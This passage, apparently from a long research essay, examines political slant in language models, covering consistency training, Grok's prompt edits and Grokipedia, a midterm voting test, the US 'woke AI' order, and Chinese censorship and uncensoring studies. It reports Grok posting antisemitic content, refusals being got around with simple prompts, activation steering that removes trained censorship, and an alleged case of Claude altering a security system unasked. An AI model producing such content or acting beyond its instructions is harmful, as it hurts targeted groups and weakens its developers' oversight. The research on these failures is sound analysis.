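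The results by topic give little support to the factual part of this argument. If scientific consensus caused the lean, it should be strongest on climate change. In the models trained on truth, left-leaning statements about climate change scored only about 0.07 points higher than right-leaning ones, compared with 0.23 for labour unions, where fewer disputes have a factual answer. On taxes and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher. Training on accurate answers doesn't always move a model left, either. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma on accurate food-safety advice, its political answers moved slightly right (−0.03).

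The training text seems a more plausible explanation. Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's corpus leans left. A model rewarded for picking out true statements might rely on whatever usually accompanies them in that corpus, such as the style and subjects of reference works and journalism, and this could also move its political answers to the left. If so, training for truth followed a learned pattern as much as training on economics did. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment on a base model whose corpus leans right.

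### Training for equal treatment

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a political slant instead of adding one. They focused more on unequal treatment than on stated opinions. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a shorter, more qualified critique.

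Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the Second Amendment, and the model has to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing and tone. Helpfulness consistency measures whether each answer does what the user asked and averages the results. Despite its name, it does not compare the two answers. A model can score well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by hedging everything.

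The method, Political Consistency Training, is reinforcement learning with two kinds of prompt, about 500 of each. Prompts that ask how good or bad something is earn a reward for a direct and substantive answer. Open prompts ("Tell me about" a topic) earn a product of two scores:

reward = balance × substance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judges balance by comparing the answer with two it wrote earlier, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. An answer midway between them gets 4, a mildly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. For substance, an answer gets 3 if it reaches a real conclusion, 1 if it hedges and 0 if it says almost nothing. The final score is the product of the two. A balanced answer with a conclusion earns 12, a mildly slanted one with a conclusion 6 and a balanced one that hedges only 4, so the model can't do well by hedging.

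| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-5.5 judged these answers, and the trained model also ranked first under three other judges. Prompting was less effective. Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised Claude's sentiment consistency to 51% but lowered its helpfulness consistency to 52%.

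The training also changed behaviour it did not target. On a scale built from simulated politicians' policy preferences, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0. It also came closer to valuing the lives of different groups equally.

The effect on accuracy is unknown because Phan and colleagues report no test of factual knowledge or general ability, but there are two reasons to expect some loss. First, the judge rewards answers that cite dates, statistics and quotations, but its instructions don't include checking them, so an invented statistic could score as well as a real one. Second, the midpoint between two slanted answers is not always accurate. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint need not be the consensus. They maintain that their method leaves settled questions alone, but they did not test this on topics where the evidence favours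 one side.

Even-handed answers have less obvious support in the pretraining text than the economics answers had. Few authors argue both sides of a dispute with equal force, though debating guides and some textbooks come close. Still, a thousand prompts were enough for this training, and the original Qwen already earned about a fifth of the available marks for even treatment. Reinforcement learning therefore probably made an uncommon way of writing more common rather than creating a new one.

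## Grok and the attempt to remove a left-leaning slant

Phan and colleagues tried to make a small model even-handed in a controlled study. Elon Musk has attempted something similar with a commercial chatbot, in public and with far less documentation. His company xAI (SpaceXAI by late 2026) makes the chatbot, Grok, which also replies to users on X, the social network he owns. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes Grok as Musk's alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning.

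### The plan to rewrite the corpus

By June 2025 Musk was complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In posts quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, he blamed the training text, writing that any foundation model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". He said xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result.

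Most steering moves a model away from its training text. Musk's plan would rewrite the text instead, so the retrained model could match its corpus closely and still have the outlook he wanted. Any gain in accuracy would depend on the model doing the rewriting, which had learned from the same uncorrected data. It could correct a mistake only if it had learned the truth elsewhere in the corpus or if someone told it what to write. Rare facts would be even harder to correct. If a birthday appears in only one obituary, there is nothing else in the corpus to check it against, and a model told to add missing information may guess.

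Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios found Holocaust denial among the replies. It is unclear which of these suggestions, if any, xAI used.

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be fairly expensive but that she wouldn't put it past xAI to try. Rewriting all of the data may not be necessary, since Tice and colleagues changed a model's behaviour considerably by adding synthetic text that made up about 1% of its training data, though on a much narrower subject than politics.

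### What a few sentences in the prompt did

The changes that outsiders could see were edits to Grok's system prompt, which take much less work than retraining a model. Two had gone wrong earlier in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt. A model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false drug trial behaved similarly, mentioning the drug when asked for career advice.

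Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The published wording required such claims to be well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in left-wing activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", Grok called the problem "vile anti-white hate" and named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time and deleted posts.

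The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI apologised in a longer statement on X and blamed the software around the model, not the model itself. For 16 hours, that software had given Grok outdated instructions to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not worry about offending people who are politically correct.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, gave Czopek a simpler explanation. He said Grok had learned partly from X posts, and a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, so telling it to be "politically incorrect" produces a flood of such posts. This is close to the persona reading. People who announce that they are being politically incorrect often share other views too, and a hostile thread is further evidence about who is likely to be replying. The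 requirement for substantiated claims evidently had less influence than those cues. xAI's account also fits this reading, since in it the model takes its character from its surroundings. But several instructions were active at once and nobody outside the company could test them separately, so outsiders can't tell from the incident which one mattered most.

Grok was less accurate in these posts but no less humanlike. The posts closely resembled what antisemitic accounts write, which developers do not want a model to imitate.

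Later that month Musk posted that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and the Hitler-praising one. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, again blamed the training data, and promised that xAI would choose the text for a future model more selectively. His diagnosis fits some of the earlier evidence. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, five right-leaning examples in a prompt hardly changed a model's answers on other subjects, but fine-tuning on such examples did change them. A prompt may therefore affect most answers too little and a few far too much.

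### What is known about later versions

Musk released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it "maximally truth-seeking". Czopek notes that xAI had already planned the release when the Hitler posts appeared. Little is public about how xAI changed the training of this and later models, or whether it ever carried out the rewrite. Outside researchers can only measure what the models produce, and their results conflict.

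Tests by Rozado in 2024 placed Grok among the left-leaning majority of models, but in a 2026 benchmark by Khetan and Khetan it was the only right-leaning model out of eight (both cited in Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, 2026). These results are consistent with a move to the right, but the comparison is weak because the tests were different. In Phan and colleagues' test of equal treatment, Grok 4.1 Fast was more consistent in tone than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, though far from even-handed.

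### Choosing candidates in 479 races

The clearest sign that Grok leans right comes from the 2026 American midterm elections. On 21 October, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each of 479 races for Congress or governor. It asked about each race three times, through the interface that developers use to build products. Convovo named the race but did not list the candidates, and it told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web.

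林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, worked out the totals from Convovo's published data.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Independent or other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Across all answers, the shares were 75% and 66%. The local electorate had only a small effect. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

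These percentages measure how consistently each model leans, not how strongly. A model that slightly favored one party in every race could choose that party almost every time. Loyal party voters would also answer this way, so each model resembles them quite well but is a very poor match for the American electorate as a whole.

OpenAI objected that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation and that the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse the same question. These refusals matter for judging the effect on voters, but less for finding out which way the models lean. According to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

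It is harder to say how much of Grok's lean comes from the model and how much from the pages it finds. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and X in 41%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The prompt demanded the name of a candidate, which a voter guide provides. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that GPT relied more on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content agreements with OpenAI.

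Convovo then switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Grok's earlier preference may have come from the sources it found by searching, but the party labels alone might have made it treat the question as partisan. A refusal also doesn't show what Grok would have answered. Listing the candidates with search left on would help to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of removing search.

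The model also influences which sources it uses, because it writes the search queries and selects which results to rely on. Parikh considers this the more important finding, since the same tendencies could affect milder questions, such as which issues matter in an election. Hidden instructions may also play a role. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. A better test would give both models the same pages. Any remaining difference in their choices would then have to come from the models or their hidden instructions.

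### Grokipedia's politicians

Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok, is the closest public equivalent to the rewritten corpus that Musk described. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and Musk has presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Researchers can compare the two directly because many of their articles cover the same people.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of American politicians in February and November 2026, using 1,614 pairs in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. Both encyclopaedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion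 ban in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence also calls him a "longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1.

In February, 89% of Republicans had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. For Democrats, the average difference was 0.001, and only 53% had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of them about people outside American politics, the average difference was 0.002.

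They then compared the differences with how 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress. The voting score runs from about −1 for the most liberal to about 1 for the most conservative. Lean rose by 0.437 per unit of this score on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia. The fitted difference between them is

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

| Voting score | Shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia |
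|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.07 (left) |
| −0.3 | about 0 |
| 0 | +0.07 (right) |
| +0.3 | +0.14 (right) |
| +0.6 | +0.20 (right) |

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. The stretching is well supported, since the ratio of the two slopes stayed close to 2 within each party, among current members of Congress and for pairs of articles of similar length. But there is also a rightward shift, because the stretch is centred on a score of −0.3, where Democrats are common. A conservative at +0.6 therefore moves about three times as far as a liberal at −0.6, and a politician exactly in the middle moves right.

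Musk's own loyalties do not seem to have guided the articles, since the Republicans he supported benefited at most slightly more than other Republicans. The 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. With so few politicians, a modest extra shift for those he supported remains possible.

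Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would be selection again, with the persona depending on the subject of the article. Their data can't show whether this is happening, because the classifier does not separate taking a side from describing a position. It places even Wikipedia's neutral prose further right for more conservative politicians. An encyclopaedia that wrote more about voting records and policy positions would therefore also look stretched. They also did not test whether another model would do the same, so the stretch may be common to language models in general and have little to do with xAI's steering.

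Vlahos and colleagues had four models (Claude, Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok itself) rate Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. The scale ran from −2, strongly biased against the person, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased in one direction or the other. On Grokipedia, ratings rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right a politician's party stood on economics, and fell by 0.10 for each standard deviation of support for gay and transgender equality. On Wikipedia, economic position made no significant difference, and each standard deviation of support for equality raised ratings by 0.08.

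All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias is in the articles and not in the judges. But the difference was small in Grok's ratings, where the average distance from neutral was 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia. Claude's averages were 0.95 and 0.71. No human readers checked the ratings. If the result holds, Grok can recognise at least some of the slant in its own articles, much as the model trained on a false law of gravity could find the error when asked to criticise a text. That would suggest that the instructions for writing the articles are one source of the slant, but Vlahos and colleagues leave open whether instructions or training data are responsible.

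Articles about liberals moved left in one study and became less favourable in the other. Both findings can be true, because an article focused on a senator's most left-wing positions may count as left-leaning without being favourable. The results may also differ because Vlahos and colleagues studied politicians from many countries and held their economic views constant.

### Whether Grok became less accurate

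Early audits criticized Grokipedia's reliability. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) found that many articles were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that errors and poor sourcing appeared where they differed. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia had more citations than Wikipedia but looser standards for them, and that some cited conversations with Grok. These audits covered the first version. Since then, the average article in the sample used by Vlahos and colleagues has shrunk from about 15,500 words to 6,500.

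In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured the accuracy of individual claims in Grokipedia. They took 1,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles that also have a Grokipedia version, extracted up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia article, and had a small OpenAI model check the claims against Wikipedia. They did the same for their own encyclopaedia, which a language model had written from memory.

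| Encyclopaedia | Supported | Contradicted | Not covered by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

Outright errors were rare in both encyclopaedias. The count of contradicted claims is also the least reliable one. In a sample of verdicts, the checking model marked 33 claims as contradicted, while a human checker marked only 24. Their totals for the other categories were closer. Most of the difference between the encyclopaedias lies in claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Some of those may be inventions, and others may be true details that Wikipedia leaves out, which Musk said he wanted to add.

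None of these measurements isolates the effect of steering. Grokipedia and LLMpedia come from different models and methods, and Wikipedia's most edited articles cover far more than politics. A proper test would need the same version of Grok to write the same articles with and without xAI's political instructions, or before and after the relevant training, and would then check claims on which left and right disagree. Outsiders can't run that test because xAI has not disclosed how it produces Grokipedia. The best evidence that steering made Grok less accurate is still the antisemitic posts, which came from a prompt that was in use for only days.

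Any slant in Grokipedia could also reach other models. AI systems cited it about 356,000 times up to March 2026, according to a count quoted by Koch and Posztos. If developers include its articles in future training data, the articles could affect later models in the way Waight and colleagues traced for state media.

### The federal order against "woke AI"

The American government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be nonpartisan and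 not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas"; the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for items such as a description of the model, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance does not set a minimum score on a neutrality test.

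There is a reasonable case for requiring both principles. Steering models towards a political goal has clearly made some of them less accurate. Axios mentions image generators from Google and Meta that produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis, apparently because the companies were correcting for a lack of diversity in their data. Much political disagreement is also about values, and a model can describe each side's values fairly without getting any fact wrong. Phan and colleagues' training made a model more even-handed, though its effect on accuracy is unknown. A citizen dealing with a government agency also cannot choose a different chatbot from the one the agency uses.

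The order's principles conflict when the evidence favours one side. A truthful answer about whether vaccines caused millions of deaths will disappoint some voters, and an answer midway between the parties would be wrong. The order puts accuracy first on factual questions, but someone still has to decide which questions are factual. That decision is hard to call neutral when the order itself describes one side's programme as a dogma. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what officials would object to and steer its model away from it.

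Ceron and colleagues found that a base model leaned left before its developers had done any post-training. A developer who left that lean alone would arguably comply with the government's ban on deliberate slant, since nobody put it there on purpose, while one who tried to correct it would be making deliberate political judgments and could push the model too far right. If the government cares about the slant of models' answers, it has to measure the answers themselves, because a developer's intentions reveal little about them.

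Vice President JD Vance directly accused AI developers of deliberate bias in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (webindia123, 2026) reports that he called the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", extremely secular and extremely progressive. He said that without accountability, they would build their worldview into every answer. His example was a claim that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he presented such bias as a threat to free speech.

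Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Vance had exempted Musk, the one owner "who's been caught doing it". The evidence on Grok supports much of that objection. xAI's instructions of July 2025 are a documented attempt to change Grok's political answers. Vance's example, even if accurate, would not show whether Claude's behaviour came from its developers' politics, its training text or a concern about discrimination. Vance has a point about the left-leaning slant, since GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats almost every time it picked between the main parties. But Grok chose Republicans nearly as consistently on the same test, so the results give no reason to exempt Musk.

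## Chinese models and the rule to uphold socialist values

The American order covers only the models the federal government buys. China regulates political content in every generative AI service offered to the public on the mainland. As a result, many companies have been steering their models towards the same official standard since 2023.

### From Article 4 to a pass mark

Since 15 August 2023, these services have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires services to adhere to "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites subversion of the state or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms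 with the internet regulator before release. The regulator counted 238 such filings in 2024, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026).

The Measures do not cover research or products not offered to the mainland public. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found no provision specifically about publishing a model's weights.

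"Core socialist values" is too vague a phrase to test, so a national standard in force since 1 November 2025 lists specific risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Eight of its 31 risks are violations of socialist values. These include subversion and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. The other 23 concern discrimination, business conduct, individual rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud division helped to draft the standard.

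Developers have to write three banks of test questions and update them at least monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last bank must include questions about China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about China. The model has to answer most of these questions without harming the nation's image, and repeating the official position is the safest way to do that. Accuracy has no comparable pass mark, and developers only have to show that they are taking technical steps to improve it.

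In its introduction, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Three places to apply the rule

A developer can start by screening the pretraining text. The standard tells developers to sample each source, such as a web domain, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must then filter whatever they keep. Rejecting whole sources could leave gaps in a model's knowledge. If a foreign newspaper exceeded the limit because of its reporting on China, the developer would have to reject its science and sports pages as well.

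For post-training, the standard suggests optimising the model on the risk questions and fine-tuning it on labelled safety examples, each approved by a human reviewer.

The third option is to put filters around the model. Companies check what users type against keyword lists, which should have at least 10,000 entries, and can suspend people who keep entering banned content. Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and erase the conversation. These filters don't come with a model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open model runs it without them. If the downloaded model still censors its answers, its training must be the cause.

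Regulators push companies to use more than one of these methods. After a campaign in 2025, officials reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models to "tell me about" 145 people, events, laws and organisations connected with Chinese politics. They took the subjects from social media posts that censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question 100 times. The table gives the exact averages from their supplement for questions in Chinese.

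| Model | Country | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan (2023) | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (2023) | US | 3% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | US | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | US | 1% | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | US | 0% | 6% |
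| GPT-4o (2025) | US | 0% | 8% |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The inaccuracy column understates how often models that refuse many questions are wrong when they do answer. Refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate, since Baichuan refused 60% of the questions and has an inaccuracy figure of only 8%. If both columns are shares of all the questions, about a fifth of the answers Baichuan gave and about a third of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. Some of these errors probably occurred because the training text rarely mentions the people in question. Pan and Xu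 accept this, but GPT-3.5 was no better a model than DeepSeek and made far fewer such errors.

Thirty of the questions were less sensitive, covering subjects such as Xi Jinping, the charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and foreign models mostly disappeared. Pan and Xu conclude that weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain the refusals, since either should affect answers to the less sensitive questions too.

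This control doesn't rule out the training text as the cause. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that Baidu's censored search engine had information about it. Subjects that pass this check are also the ones Chinese web pages discuss, so a model trained on censored text would do better on them even if its developer had added no censorship.

The comparison between languages is better evidence. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese web, but English text covers the Tiananmen Square massacre at length. If the models refused because of missing Chinese text, a Chinese model should answer freely in English. The Chinese models did refuse less in English, but that drop was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. A habit of refusing learned from Chinese text might carry over into English, but the training data of American models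 very probably includes Chinese state media too, and those models almost never refused. This suggests that much of the difference between Chinese and foreign models comes from something the Chinese developers did.

The timing of releases also suggests that regulation increased refusals, though this evidence comes from one model. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the other three. Its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu stress that they compared existing models rather than running an experiment, so they cannot show that regulation caused the refusals.

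### Official answers in place of refusals

Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023, and current ones behave differently. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked recent models hundreds of politically sensitive questions on behalf of Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The latest DeepSeek model still refused often. Most of the other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, as one would expect if developers train them to answer the standard's question banks.

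The results also varied widely between models. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives.

Ozerov scores each answer from −1 to +1. A high score means the answer agrees with official narratives, describes the government favourably or supports its authority. The score measures political lean, not accuracy. A favourable answer can be true, and a carefully balanced answer about a well-documented massacre would score zero. The scores, especially DeepSeek's, also depend on whether a refusal counts as neutral or as fully pro-China.

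Refusal rates alone are no longer enough to measure censorship, as a repeat of Pan and Xu's questions on a newer model shows. According to anoni.net, the company Interpretic AI put the questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and another language model judged 98 of Qwen's answers to the 113 sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. This figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates in the original study, which were all much lower, because an answer can be censored without being a refusal. Interpretic does not name the judging model or say whether anyone checked its judgments.

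Ozerov also found that the lean varied with the language and setting. As in Waight and colleagues' audits, most models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Chinese models were generally less favourable to China when a system prompt stated that a US company was using them, and when they ran inside software for coding agents, where they also refused less often.

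The persona reading explains this fairly well, since the language and the stated location are evidence about who is asking and what kind of assistant should reply. Questions sent through a coding tool also differ from the chat questions that developers probably trained on, so the training may carry over to them less. If this is right, Chinese post-training has mostly taught the models when to give the official answer, without replacing their other answers. Ozerov's comparison can't confirm this, because nobody outside the companies knows what the training examples were.

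### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model should contain little information about a subject if developers filtered that subject out of the pretraining text, but the information should still be there if they restricted the subject only in post-training. Most of the evidence suggests that they restricted it only in post-training, at least for well-known subjects.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so readers can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared them for 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the prompt than the answer did. This is only modest evidence of hidden knowledge, because reasoning tends to repeat the question and can be longer than the answer.

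The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model refused 45% of the time. When it refused, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, followed by a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

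In other cases R1 skips its reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter version and found that in 96% of refusals the reasoning stopped as soon as it began. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 queries, it refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore a good sign that a refusal is coming, but not the main cause.

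*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) changed the model's internal activity directly. The researchers looked for a direction v, a list of numbers that tracks how strongly the model tends to skip its reasoning. They then replaced the activity h with

h + λv,

using a negative λ to push the model away from skipping. With λ = −1, a small Qwen model trained on R1's answers listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square incident is a taboo subject, including government censorship. A single direction that applies to every prompt can hardly contain facts about 1989, so the model must have had them already.

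A comparison of two DeepSeek models also suggests that the censorship came late. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Using only prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the difference between the models, and the result doesn't show that V3's answers were correct.

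Researchers now use these models to test ways of extracting hidden information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) provides 90 questions with lists of true facts, so others can measure how many of those facts each technique extracts from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. This is a better test than counting refusals, because a fluent but false answer gets no credit.

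The result resembles the case of the false law of gravity, which a model used in its calculations but could still identify as wrong. The result may not hold for obscure subjects. Pan and Xu asked about the death of a village leader in Zhejiang and a riot in the city of Shishou, which may appear only rarely in any model's training text. Censorship of the web and filtering of the data could have permanently removed knowledge of these events.

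### Removing the censorship

Chinese open models are popular outside China. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. Several companies have therefore tried to train the censorship out of these models.

The best-known attempt is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI search company Perplexity released in 2025. Perplexity trained the model further to answer questions that R1 avoids, then used human and model judges to test it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. It also tested the model's mathematics and reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the two models on general knowledge, reading and two mathematics tests, and reports that the retraining did not lower overall performance.

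R1 1776 shows that R1's general ability did not depend on the censorship. It is weaker evidence that the censored facts were already in R1, because Perplexity's training may have supplied some of them. Perplexity also calls the model unbiased, but its test can't establish that, because a model that stops evading questions could still give wrong answers or be biased in the opposite direction.

Companies report similar results for newer models, in each case using their own measurements.

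| Model | Company | Censored or propagandistic answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Interpretic describes its method only as a targeted edit to the weights. The company cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. Hirundo uses what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove one behaviour and leave other abilities intact. Anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's results by 1 November 2026.

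Ordinary retraining does not reliably have this effect. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models kept Chinese political positions after Japanese companies retrained them for the Japanese market. Ozerov found that the original positions sometimes came back even in Qwen models retrained specifically to reduce the lean. Training on other subjects thus leaves the official answers in place, although training aimed at those answers changes them fairly easily. Tice and colleagues found much the same for the conduct of AI assistants.

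### Claimed costs outside politics

Political steering has not prevented Chinese developers from building models that are very good at mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that in early 2025, in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, including two of competition mathematics and one of software repair. The steering may still have made R1 less capable, since nobody has published results for the same model trained without it. The closest available comparison is with R1 1776, and it suggests that any loss of general ability was small.

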